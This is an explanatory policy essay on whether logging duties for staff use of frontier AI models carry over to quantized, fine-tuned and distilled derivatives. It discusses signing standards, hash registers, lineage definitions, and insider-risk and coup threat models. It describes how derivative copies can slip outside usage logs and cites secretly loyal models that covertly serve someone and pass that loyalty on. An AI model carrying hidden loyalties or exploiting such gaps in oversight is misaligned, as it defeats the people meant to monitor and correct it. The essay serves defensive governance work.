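# Do usage-logging duties on a frontier AI model carry over to its fine-tuned, distilled and quantized derivatives?

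## What a usage log records, and how a derivative can fall outside it

A usage log records who ran an AI model, which model they ran, when, and with what inputs and outputs. Some researchers have proposed that AI developers keep such a log of their own staff's use of the most capable models, so that no small group inside a company can secretly use one to gain power. A covered model is one that this duty applies to. But models are easy to copy and alter, so an employee with legitimate access can make a second model that keeps much of the first one's ability. Whether the duty applies to the second model depends on whether the rule covers one exact set of weights, every model descended from them, any model above some level of capability, or all use of the developer's systems. No published rule appears to address this case directly. These four options come from signing standards, security standards,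 laws and policy papers that deal with related problems.

### Weights, checkpoints and derivatives

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), a law on frontier AI, defines a model's weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training changes the weights many times, and developers save exact copies along the way, called checkpoints. To run the model, a computer loads a checkpoint into memory and uses its numbers to calculate an output from an input. Anyone who has the weights and software that can load them can run the model.

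Software separate from the model, typically the service that receives people's requests, writes the log. A file of weights contains no record of who has run it.

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights or trained on its outputs, and the original is called its parent. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so a copy at 4 bits per weight needs roughly a quarter of the memory of a copy at 16. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often to make it better at one kind of task or to change how it behaves. Distillation is training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student can be much smaller and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. All three techniques are routine, and most people use them only to save money or improve a product.

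### Why anyone wants staff use on record

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines a political risk, that one person or a small group could seize a state using AI systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. One route is exclusive access. When they wrote, in April 2025, many employees of an AI company could use its strongest models, and the public received a more restricted version some months later. They expect fewer people to have that early access in future. Companies will probably limit access to dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive could demand access without restrictions or monitoring, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. Once AI systems do most of the research, fewer human colleagues will need the models or be around to notice who else is using them.

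Secret loyalty is the other route that bears on logging. A secretly loyal model appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. An executive with sole control of strong research models could have them insert the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on until a government or an army deployed one of the descendants. Because such tampering uses a capable model, Forethought wants companies to log internal use and review the logs for signs of attempts.

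The paper does not expect refusals and live monitoring to be enough. Some misuse looks like lawful work, such as lobbying or finding software flaws so they can be fixed, and a pattern may emerge only over many sessions. It therefore recommends that people who also know each user's role and duties review the logs later. For models without guardrails, it suggests allowing access only through interfaces that log and monitor use, requiring permission from several people, or not training such models at all. It also notes that any fine-tuning can produce a model that acts against its original specification, and that technical staff often fine-tune models in their work, but it leaves this problem to further research.

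This argument concerns future systems and incentives, and does not rest on cases of AI company insiders who attempted anything of the kind. The paper also concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. It replies that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who act only if the chance falls to them, and that safeguards imposing little burden are harder to justify removing. By the same reasoning, if logging slows down every small experiment, researchers will have a fair case for exempting experimental copies, which are derivatives.

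There are reasons to log usage besides the risk of a coup. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts insiders as one of two main sources of danger from internal models. The other is a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. An employee or contractor might use a model to help build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, sabotage the company's research, or steal the weights. Companies often use their strongest models before anyone outside knows of them. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

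The guide sorts the evidence about such risks into means, motive and opportunity. An insider's means are their own skills plus any help the internal model gives beyond what public models already offer. Motive covers background checks, past security violations and the handling of staff who cause concern. Opportunity covers access controls and monitoring, including logging. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators, in a confidential annex, whether they log all interactions with internal models and whether they analyse the logs for unusual patterns. They also want developers to report how many people can query a model, how many can fine-tune it and how many can reach the weights. They quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which acknowledges that the company's security standard cannot yet stop sophisticated insiders.

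The IAPS scheme shows what a derivative changes, although the guide does not apply it to this question. If the derivative keeps most of the parent's ability, the insider's means are about the same as before. If the log does not cover the derivative, the insider has more opportunity. A developer that cites complete logging of the parent as evidence of safety would then be claiming more than it knows.

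### What the law requires, and what developers disclose

None of the three main sets of rules on internal use appears to require a log of each use. California's act requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. Logging could become binding indirectly, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to log staff use would have to do so, and whether that covered derivatives would depend on the framework's wording. The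 act's list of catastrophic risks is also narrower than Forethought's concern. It includes expert help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control, but not a seizure of power by the people who run the models.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (January 2026), a bill that rewrites New York's RAISE Act, repeats California's internal-use duties almost word for word and sends the summaries to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Its sections on transparency and reporting contain no duty to log individual uses. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

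The relevant EU text is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must protect against insider threats, describe their security measures, and give the European AI Office an account of how a model has been used and how they expect to use it. That account could draw on a log, but it could also be a few paragraphs of prose. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the detailed reports on a model are due only when a company places it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's processes. None of these provisions amounts to a log of who used the model and what they did with it.

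On voluntary logging, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers disclose whether they log interactions, roughly how many employees have access, and whether their internal models are fine-tuned or distilled variants of public ones. Their two examples of existing practice concern the monitoring of AI agents: OpenAI has described how it monitors internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, and David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Neither example establishes that a company logs every use by every employee, let alone every use of every derivative.

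Charnock and colleagues also expect much of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a developer has to build and reconcile an inventory of its internal models. If so, some developers may not yet have the complete list that a duty to log the use of derivatives would require. Yet the four disclosures they would ask for first include neither the relation between internal and public models nor the number of people with access.

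### Why one model becomes many

Developers usually have more than one version of a model. They train public versions to refuse harmful requests, but for research they often prefer "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept helpful-only snapshots alongside the standard model during training, and used such versions to measure the model's capabilities in a virology trial and in tests of influence operations. Versions without refusals are therefore ordinary research tools, but they would also be the most useful versions to an insider with bad intentions.

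Internal models also keep changing. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only in-house does not have to stay stable between releases, as a customer product does. Its developer can regularly fine-tune it on company data, connect it to new tools, and split it into variants that serve different purposes and develop separately. They also note that outside customers use metered and logged interfaces with limited permissions, while some employees can change an internal system's instructions and its connections to other tools. Their account is qualitative and describes what companies can do more than how many variants any one of them holds.

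They identify three gaps in the rules as a result: it is often unclear whether internal systems are in scope, assessments happen at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist. To illustrate the second gap, they describe a developer that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and adds tools throughout February. By March the system may be substantially different, but the developer has no duty to disclose the change, because its own criteria treated each step as too small to matter. A list of covered models drawn up in January would go out of date in the same way.

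According to the IAPS guide, a developer with several similar models in use may cover only the riskiest in its risk report and explain why the argument extends to the others. This approach doesn't work for usage logs, because a complete log of one model's use contains nothing about the use of the others.

### Three ways the duty can lapse

Suppose a rule requires a developer to log every staff use of one named model. A researcher there makes a 4-bit copy so she can run a batch of routine tests on a smaller machine. She has permission to read the weights and is hiding nothing. Her copy can still fall outside the duty in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The laws and papers above do not distinguish between these ways, but the distinction follows from how a log works.

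The rule may no longer apply. The numbers in her file differ from those in the checkpoint that the rule names, so on a narrow reading she is not using the covered model. The company may still log her tests out of habit, but nobody has to keep those entries or show them to an auditor. Better drafting can fix this lapse of scope.

Now suppose that the rule clearly includes 4-bit copies. The company's log comes from the service through which staff normally query the model, and the researcher's test machine does not run that service, so the log has no entry for the researcher's use. The company is in breach, perhaps without anyone there realising it. A wider definition would not fix this. The company needs engineering work to record such use, and custody of the weights, meaning control over where copies are kept and who may run them.

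Finally, she may run the copy through the logging service, which stores every input and output under the name she gave her experiment. An auditor who later searches for uses of the covered model will find none of hers, because the records no longer show which model was behind them. Unlike a missing entry, this lapse of identification can sometimes be corrected afterwards, if someone can connect the experiment's name to the parent model.

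The three can also occur together, and one can lead to another. A company that reads the rule narrowly has little reason to install recording software on its test machines or to note which parent each copy came from. If a legislature later amended the rule to include 4-bit copies, the researcher's next batch of tests might still go unrecorded, or be logged under a name no auditor would think to search for.

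## First view: the duty is tied to one exact set of weights

The narrowest version of the duty applies to one named checkpoint and requires a log of every use of it. Software engineers have standard tools for identifying a file exactly, and AI companies have begun to apply them to models. The tools' designers wanted to detect tampering and prove who published a model. None of their standards requires logging use, so the rule examined here extends their work.

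### How to identify a checkpoint

A cryptographic hash is a short number that software computes from the full contents of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and anyone who has the file can recompute it.

A hash alone doesn't show who produced a file, so a developer adds a digital signature, computed from the hash and a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) format for signing models. A model usually comes as several files, including weights and settings. OMS lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list, in a separate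 file, so signing leaves the model unchanged. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

Signing a model can also create a log. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, announces a tool that gives models transparent signatures, which means a public log records each signing. A company can search the log for signatures it did not authorise, but the log doesn't stop an insider with access to the company's signing identity from misusing it. The log also can't replace a usage log, because running a signed model adds nothing to it.

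A valid signature on a stored file also doesn't establish which file a server is running. Hardware attestation is meant to establish this by having certain processors sign a statement of what they have loaded. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that a developer sign a record for each deployment, containing the hash of the deployed weights, the hardware's statement and a new key. The server would use that key to sign every output together with the weights' hash, the time, a hash of the request and a sequence number.

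This comes close to a usage-log entry, but it doesn't name the person who made the request, and it holds only hashes of the input and output, whereas a reviewer would need the text. It is also only a proposal, set out in one person's Internet-Draft dated March 2026 and due to expire on 2 October 2026. Sharif acknowledges in the draft that no production system signs outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data.

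### Why a small change gives an unrelated hash

If one bit of a file changes, about half the bits of its hash change, with no pattern to show how similar the two files are. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes a single bit in the usual encoding, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight among billions has the same effect on the hash of a model's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a paper on recognising related models, says hashes cannot establish that one model descends from another because they no longer match after any modification of the weights.

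Storing the weights at 8 bits changes almost the whole file. A common method divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a whole number to be multiplied by that scale. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 12, and the model uses 0.12 when it runs. The model's answers may hardly change, but the new file's hash has no relation to the original's.

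Even without tampering, two copies of a model at the same precision can have different hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, converted a model with 1.5 billion weights into four compressed formats on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, using the open-source program llama.cpp. Under default settings, the two computers produced different files for three of the four formats. The files differed because one computer multiplied and added in a single step while the other rounded in between, which sometimes led the program to choose a different scale for a block of weights. One compiler setting made all four pairs identical, with no measurable effect on quality in the one format they checked. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without.

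In another of their tests, two files had different bytes but represented exactly the same numbers. "One exact set of weights" can therefore mean the same numbers or the same bytes, and a hash checks only for the same bytes. Whoever drafts the rule also has to choose what to hash. CoSAI suggests that a single hash could cover the whole collection of files, but that hash would change if someone edited a settings file without changing the weights. Sharif hashes only the weights, in a fixed order, which suits a logging duty better.

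### The case for an exact rule

Once the rule specifies the hash, the developer, a regulator and a court can all use the same calculation to determine whether a given file is the covered model. A company could hardly argue that a different file happened to have the same hash, since Sharif's figure for SHA-256 (128-bit collision resistance) means that finding any two files with the same hash would take around 2^128 attempts. Where a breach carries a penalty, it is also fair that staff and employers can find out beforehand whether the duty applies.

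The check takes little time. Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023) reports that signing a 14-gigabyte model took 2.1 seconds and verifying it took 1.8 seconds. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about two minutes to verify, though larger systems may not sustain the rate. *Sentry* (2025) hashes models on graphics processors because loading a very large model into ordinary memory to hash it adds significant overhead. But a server needs to run the check only when it loads a model, and can then answer any number of requests.

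Safety evidence is also tied to particular checkpoints, because an evaluation runs on one saved set of weights. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document that describes the model and its tests. CoSAI would let a developer sign the claim that a model with a given hash achieved a given test score. When a developer tests several versions, as Anthropic did with the helpful-only snapshots of Mythos Preview, this would show which result belongs to which version. This argument supports naming checkpoints precisely, but it gives less support to limiting the logging duty to the named checkpoint. A developer knows less about what a derivative can do if nobody has tested it, so the lack of tests is a weak reason not to log its use.

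Finally, an exact rule interferes little with research. This is an advantage because, as Forethought points out, light safeguards are harder to justify removing. But the rule is light because it exempts the experimental copies that researchers constantly make, including the ones an insider might want.

### How signing standards treat parents and children

Participants in the OpenSSF Model Signing project have discussed how a child model's signature should relate to its parent's when someone fine-tunes, quantizes, distils or merges models. One position is that the two signatures should be independent because the child consists entirely of new files. An 8-bit version, for example, has little binary resemblance to its 32-bit parent, so a signature over the parent's bytes does not apply to the child's.

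A developer who signs each model independently can still record its parentage elsewhere. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by project contributor ralphbean, distinguishes the OMS signature, which covers integrity and authenticity, from a signed provenance statement on how the model was built and a signed bill of materials that lists its components, including datasets and foundation models. Under that division, the parent's identity belongs in the provenance statement or the bill of materials, so a logging rule that relied on the OMS signature alone would miss it.

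CoSAI goes further and asks for a separate signature on every derivative, whether retrained, fine-tuned, distilled or quantized. It describes three levels of maturity, though only in outline. At the first level, a company signs each model as a sealed file. At the second, which CoSAI calls signature chaining and lineage, the signatures also verifiably link a model to the models it depends on. The third adds structured records of how the company developed the model, which automated policies can check.

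Sharif proposes a specific record format for quantization. Whoever makes the compressed copy signs a record containing the hash of the source weights, the hash of the copy, the method, the software used and the size of the errors introduced in each layer. An auditor with this record could use the copy's hash to find the parent. The draft has no equivalent record for fine-tuning or distillation.

These records depend on the word of whoever made the copy. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on a compressed file proves that the file came from the key holder, but does not prove that it is a faithful copy of the signed original. They propose repeating the conversion from the original weights and comparing hashes, which works only if the maker recorded the conversion in enough detail. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that offer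 models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed copies. None recorded all the inputs their procedure requires.

They then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of those repositories. Using only the information on each model's description page, they reproduced one exactly. After they added the precision used for each part of the model and the compiler's rounding setting, they reproduced seven. They could not recreate the calibration data, a file of statistics that guides the compression, even from the same text and software version, so a developer would have to keep the original file.

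The 198 repositories are public, and third parties made many of the files, so the result does not measure what AI developers record internally. A developer that controls its own conversions could easily save all these details. The tests also cover only one program running on ordinary processors. Checking a fine-tuned or distilled model this way would require repeating the training, and the result would match exactly only if every step were reproducible.

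### What happens to the 4-bit copy

Under this view, the researcher who runs a 4-bit copy of a covered model on a test machine has no duty to log its use, because the copy's hash differs from the one in the rule. This is true however closely the copy's answers match the parent model's.

The other two lapses follow. If the company's software starts logging only when a server loads a file with the listed hash, loading her copy never starts the logging. If the software logs everything, the entries for her tests contain the hash of the 4-bit file, and an auditor cannot identify the parent model from that hash. The company has still complied with the rule as written.

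Fine-tuning produces a stranger result, because whether the duty continues would depend on how the developer stores the model. Developers commonly either change the weights themselves or leave them alone and keep the adjustments in a small additional file, which the server combines with the weights when it runs the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the second arrangement needs a measurement that covers both files and the link between them. Under a rule that names only the parent's hash, a fine-tuned model stored in two files would still contain the covered weights, so the duty would continue. The same model stored as a single file would fall outside the rule, even though the two versions behave alike.

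A signed record of parentage, or a successful attempt to reproduce the copy, would show which model the copy came from. The duty would extend to the copy only if the rule also covered every copy whose parent is covered. The duty would then depend on descent and would no longer be tied to one exact set of weights.

### A register of approved hashes

A stronger repair still uses exact hashes, but the developer maintains a register of approved ones and its machines load only weights that match an entry. CoSAI describes most of this approach. It says organisations can use signatures to filter which models run on their infrastructure, and should ideally verify a model immediately before loading it from disk into memory. CoSAI recommends this to keep out altered or untrusted models, and does not connect it with usage logs.

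For the register to support a logging duty, each entry would also have to name the model's parent, if it has one, and machines would have to load registered models only with logging switched on. The researcher's test machine would then not load her 4-bit copy until it was registered. To register it, she would submit its hash, the parent's hash and the conversion settings. After approval, the machine would load the copy and log her tests, and an auditor could look up the copy's hash in the register to find its parent. A distilled student would need its own entry too, because its hash would not already be in the register.

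A register entry may name the wrong parent or none. The model would still have to be logged, but under a misleading description. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how models are made, suggests storing model fingerprints alongside such records for cases where hashes are not enough. This raises the separate question of whether anyone can recognise a derivative from its weights.

The register would also need many entries. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer fine-tunes an internal system every day in February, which would add about 28 entries for that one system. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification*, current methods have to measure the entire model again each time, even if fine-tuning changed only some of the weights. Quantized copies need not add many entries. Liu and Tsai ran a conversion ten times with the same program on the same machine and got the same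 file every time, so a developer that made all its copies with one standard setup would avoid accidental variants.

Automatic registration would spare researchers most of the delay. But a register that accepts every submission is only an inventory, and somebody has to decide which models need a person's approval. If a single executive can approve entries or waive the logging condition, the register offers little protection against the secret use that worries Forethought. Forethought suggests requiring permission from several people for models without guardrails, and the same requirement could apply to changes in the register.

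The register ties the duty to machines instead of the model. Under the original rule, the developer had to log a use only if the model matched one listed hash. With a register, every model that runs is listed and every use is logged, so logging depends on which machines have to check the register. A test machine without that check would still run the 4-bit copy and record nothing. A duty that covers the developer's systems, whatever model they run, would face the problem of enforcing the check across a whole data centre.

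## Second view: the duty passes to every model made from the covered one

Under an inheritance rule, a developer must log staff use of every listed model and of every model made from at least one model the duty already covers. The duty therefore applies to a 4-bit copy of a fine-tuned version of a listed model, even though the copy is two steps removed from the list. The researcher with the 4-bit copy would have to log her tests, regardless of her file's hash.

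To apply the rule, someone has to define "made from". Companies that track licence terms and security flaws have already had to do this, and whoever writes a logging rule could build on their work.

### Why the duty should follow descent

Anyone who quantizes, fine-tunes or distils a covered model gets much of the result of its training without paying for that training again. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large teacher to a small student with minimal performance loss. This is a general description, not a measurement. But if it is roughly right, a rule that exempts the student would leave out most of the skills that made the teacher worth logging.

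Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. They point out that derivatives often keep the parent's capabilities, because these are in the weights, but that conditions on use survive only if each new publisher restates them. An inheritance rule would apply the logging duty to derivatives even if their publishers didn't restate it.

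Developers can also apply the rule before anyone has tested the new model. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that a derivation either happened or did not, while similarity between models is a matter of degree and may weaken over several modifications. A developer that knows which models its staff made from the covered one can therefore tell immediately which models the duty applies to.

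### Cisco's definition of descent

One detailed public definition is the Model Provenance Constitution, by the network-equipment company Cisco. It accompanies a tool for detecting related models that Cisco released in April 2026 (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). Cisco defines provenance as the verifiable history of how a model's trained weights came about. It lists five conditions, any one of which is enough to link two models, and nine mechanisms by which people make one model from another. Cisco's summary does not assign the mechanisms to the conditions, so the grouping below is based on their descriptions.

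| Condition | What happened | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Someone copied the model byte for byte | Identity and reformatting (exact copies) |
| Direct descent | Training started from a trained checkpoint | Fine-tuning; continued pretraining on more general data; training with a changed vocabulary; adapters, which keep the adjustments in a small separate file |
| Indirect descent | A student learned from a teacher | Knowledge distillation |
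| Mechanical transformation | Someone converted or combined weights without training | Identity and reformatting (new file formats); quantization and compression; structural changes that keep existing weights; merging |
| Transitivity | Several of these steps happened in sequence | Any combination |

Cisco also names eight kinds of resemblance that do not make one model a derivative of another. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture as Llama 2, but it is not a derivative because its developers trained it from scratch. The 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 are not derivatives of each other either. The same is true of models in one family that developers trained from scratch on different text, and of models from separate training runs that began with the same random seed. Two models can also have a similar design, the same dimensions, the same vocabulary or the same training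 objective without either being a derivative of the other.

These exclusions make sense for licensing. Without them, Cisco argues, a licence claim could extend to every model with a common architecture. But they leave a gap in usage logging. A developer may train a large model and a slightly smaller one from scratch on the same data, and an insider could use either for much the same purposes. If the list names the larger model, the duty would cover the smaller one only if the developer listed it too.

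### Four derivatives under the definition

The researcher's 4-bit copy was made by mechanically transforming the covered model. Under this view, the logging duty therefore applies to the copy, and nobody has to compare its answers with the original model's.

A fine-tuned model descends directly from its parent. Cisco's list of mechanisms includes adapters, so how the developer stores the fine-tuned model makes no difference here, though it would under an exact rule.

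Cisco expressly includes student models as indirect descendants. Deciding what counts as distillation is harder. Chang and colleagues note that the Constitution links a student to its teacher after formal distillation, but does not currently link two models merely because one trained on text the other wrote (synthetic data). Suppose a team has a covered model write a million worked solutions and trains a new model on them. If the aim is to reproduce the covered model's skill, this fits the Frontier Model Forum's description of distillation, but under Cisco's definition the team could argue that it had only generated data.

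A logging rule can close this gap by naming both. *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on an open-source licensing forum, quotes a draft licence that does so. The licence's definition of derivative materials includes models developed by transferring the original's outputs, through distillation or synthetic data, for a purpose such as replicating the original. The purpose clause would weaken a logging rule, since the student model's capabilities don't depend on why it was made.

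A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Cisco's definition requires only one link to a covered model, so the duty applies to the merged model even if only one parent is covered. On a literal reading, it would still apply if the covered model contributed only 1% to the average. Cisco expects to revise the definition to account for developments such as merging.

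Merging models with different licences already causes some trouble among public models. Xu and colleagues studied merged models with at least one parent whose licence restricted use on ethical grounds. When the parents' terms conflicted, 6.6% of the merged models moved to a more permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. The difference is small, and the age of the models may account for part of it. Still, a logging rule should state that one covered parent is enough for the duty to apply, or whoever merges the models will have to decide whether it does.

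### Registration, coverage by default and release

To extend custody of a covered model to its derivatives, the developer would register each derivative when somebody makes it. The entry would list the new model's hash, its parent or parents, the method, the maker, the date and the file's location. With a register of approved hashes, the check comes later, when a machine is about to load the model. When a derivative is being made, its maker knows the parent, and the software usually has the parent's file open.

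Existing record formats could hold most of this. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, describes signed manifests that list source files as "ingredients". Chang and colleagues describe a bill of materials for models that could record base checkpoints, derivation methods, merges, teacher models and the models that generated synthetic data. They leave open whether anyone should require it. The entries on teachers and data generators would matter most for a logging duty, because a student model may share no weights with them.

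The duty would then apply to the new model by default. Its maker would not have to judge whether it is capable enough to matter, and would not need permission to make or run it. In the researcher's case, the conversion program could write the register entry and the test machine could log her tests, so she would hardly notice the rule.

A model would stay covered until a documented decision released it from the logging duty. If a team distilled a covered model into a tiny student that could only sort customers' emails, someone outside the team would record why the student no longer needs logging, what evidence supports this, and when the decision takes effect. Most experimental copies would never need such a decision, because their makers delete them within days and the register only has to show the deletion.

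Data from Hugging Face show what happens when makers of derivatives may leave out the parent model's terms. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues collected data on 2,142,823 models there and identified 1,033,781 links between parents and derivatives. They followed the descendants of 1,916 models with ethical-use restrictions for up to ten steps. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, leaving about a fifth after three steps. By the seventh step, only 9% of descendants had enough public evidence to determine whether restrictions applied.

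These are mostly strangers passing on licence terms, so the rates are weak evidence about colleagues who share an employer and a storage system. The comparison of remedies is more useful. Xu and colleagues found that copying missing terms from the parent made a difference only with near-complete enforcement, because some model families have no upstream terms to copy. A policy that also required a declaration for those families worked at moderate enforcement. For a developer's register, this favours a mandatory entry for every new model, which would state when a model has no parent. If only derivatives need entries, an auditor cannot tell an original model from a derivative that someone forgot to register.

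### Why the moment of making matters

Quantizing or fine-tuning a covered model requires reading its weights, and distilling it requires running it. If the developer already logs every read of the weights and every run of the model, it has a record of these acts before the derivative is finished. The existing duty therefore applies to making the derivative, even if lawyers later disagree about whether it also covers the derivative's use.

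An ordinary usage log records only runs of the model. Simple quantization reads the weights without running the model, so the log has no entry for it. The duty therefore has to cover reading the weights as well.

Distillation leaves a fuller record, since the covered model has to answer many requests and the log contains them all. However, the model may produce the text long before anyone trains on it. One team might have it write practice problems in January, and another team might use them to train a new model in June. The January entries would show who produced the text but not how it was later used. To link those entries to the June training run, the developer would have to label stored text with the model that wrote it and list the run's sources.

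The duty also needs to cover later generations. Making a 4-bit copy of a fine-tuned model reads the fine-tuned model's weights, which does not appear in the original model's log, so the developer has a record only if the duty already applied to the fine-tuned model. The developer therefore logs each read and run of a covered model, registers any model that results, and logs the reads and runs of that model too. The weakness is that a missing entry for one model also leaves every model derived from it unprotected, because nobody has to log reads of an unregistered model.

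### Two older regimes

Governments face a similar problem with secret documents, which officials copy, quote and summarise. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out US rules for "derivative classification". People who reproduce, extract or summarise classified information must copy its markings onto the new document and identify themselves on it. They do not need the authority to classify information in the first place. If a document draws on several sources, its writer must list them and apply the longest period of classification among them.

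Lifting a classification takes more authority than passing it on. In general, only the official who made the original decision, a successor or supervisor with the same authority, or someone with a written delegation can lift it. Under a similar logging rule, any researcher could pass the duty on to a new model, but only a few named people could exempt a model from it. Given Forethought's concern about executives, an exemption should require approval from more than one of those people.

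The order also limits inheritance. No information may stay classified indefinitely, and records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies. Twenty-five years would be far too long for AI models, but a logging duty could end on a set date or when the parent leaves the list. Under the order, writers must also put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum where practicable, so that the rest can circulate more freely. Most derivatives have no equivalent, because training on a covered model's outputs can change every weight in a student, which leaves no separate part to restrict.

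Nuclear safeguards offer a closer parallel to the problem of dilution. IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets the terms on which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency keeps one inventory of such material in each state, whatever its origin, and the state regularly reports changes. Under paragraph 11, safeguards end when the agency determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted so far that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". Termination therefore depends on what anyone could still do with the material, as judged by the agency rather than the state that holds it. NRC's *§ 75.28 Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018) repeats these criteria in US regulations. The government requests termination,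 the IAEA may agree, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the companies affected.

Hogue, Moran and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, propose a way to turn this wording into a number. They compare the effort of recovering nuclear material from waste with the effort of extracting uranium from ore that contains 1,000 grams per tonne. Their formula is

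T = c × W × Σ(k × E × H × V)

T is the highest concentration at which safeguards may end, and W is the amount of material that matters for a weapon. The sum covers five processing steps. For each step, E is the effort relative to ore, k is the step's weight in the total, and H and V adjust for radiation hazard and volume. The constant c is set so that T is 1,000 grams per tonne for natural uranium in ore. The permitted concentration rises with the difficulty of recovery. At equal effort, the limit for plutonium would be only 0.8 grams per tonne, because W is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 10,000 kilograms for natural uranium. Hogue and colleagues based the effort values on expert judgement and expect to revise them.

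The principle behind the formula is that recovering the material from waste should be less attractive than getting it in other ways. By analogy, a developer could release a derivative once it offers an insider no more help than models that anyone can already use. Unlike diluted plutonium, which does not become more plentiful, a weak derivative can become stronger with further training, so a release should lapse if someone trains the model again.

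### Lineage has no natural end

The main objection to an inheritance rule is that it has no clear stopping point. Cisco's transitivity condition sets no maximum number of steps, and modern models have long ancestries. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace the documented dependencies of four language-model releases. They found 1,060, in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the developers themselves didn't know about. The search used only public documents, so the true number is probably higher.

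Their definition is much broader than Cisco's. A direct dependency is anything that affects the new model's training or weights, including models that generated its training data, filtered it or converted scanned pages into text. The dependencies of a direct dependency also count as direct. For example, the language model SmolLM3 trained on a mathematics collection that depended on a classifier trained on material from a Llama model. Models that only helped developers evaluate their work count as indirect. If a logging duty followed every direct dependency, a covered model that only filtered web pages would pass the duty to each model trained on those pages. A developer that used its best model to prepare data for the next would soon owe the duty on most of its models, including some that could not help anyone seize power.

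Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens (the fragments into which software divides text), and a covered model generated 100 billion of them, or 1%. Under the Constitution as Chang and colleagues describe it, the duty would not pass to the new model, because synthetic data alone does not create a link. Under the definition that Adhikesaven and colleagues use, the covered model is a direct dependency, and a rule based on that definition would pass the duty on in full. If the new model then generates 1% of its successor's training data, the covered model's share is 0.01% by simple multiplication, but that rule would still treat the successor exactly like a 4-bit copy of the covered model.

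One reply is to set a minimum share, say 5%, below which the duty does not pass on. Both models in the example would then fall outside it. The rule is easy to apply if the developer has labelled its data, but the share of text is a poor guide to the share of ability. The 100 billion tokens might be lightly reworded web pages that add very little, or they might be worked solutions to hard problems, all used in the final stage of training, that supply much of the new model's skill in mathematics. The developer could reduce this problem by measuring the share at each stage, since the share would be 100% in a final stage made up entirely of those solutions.

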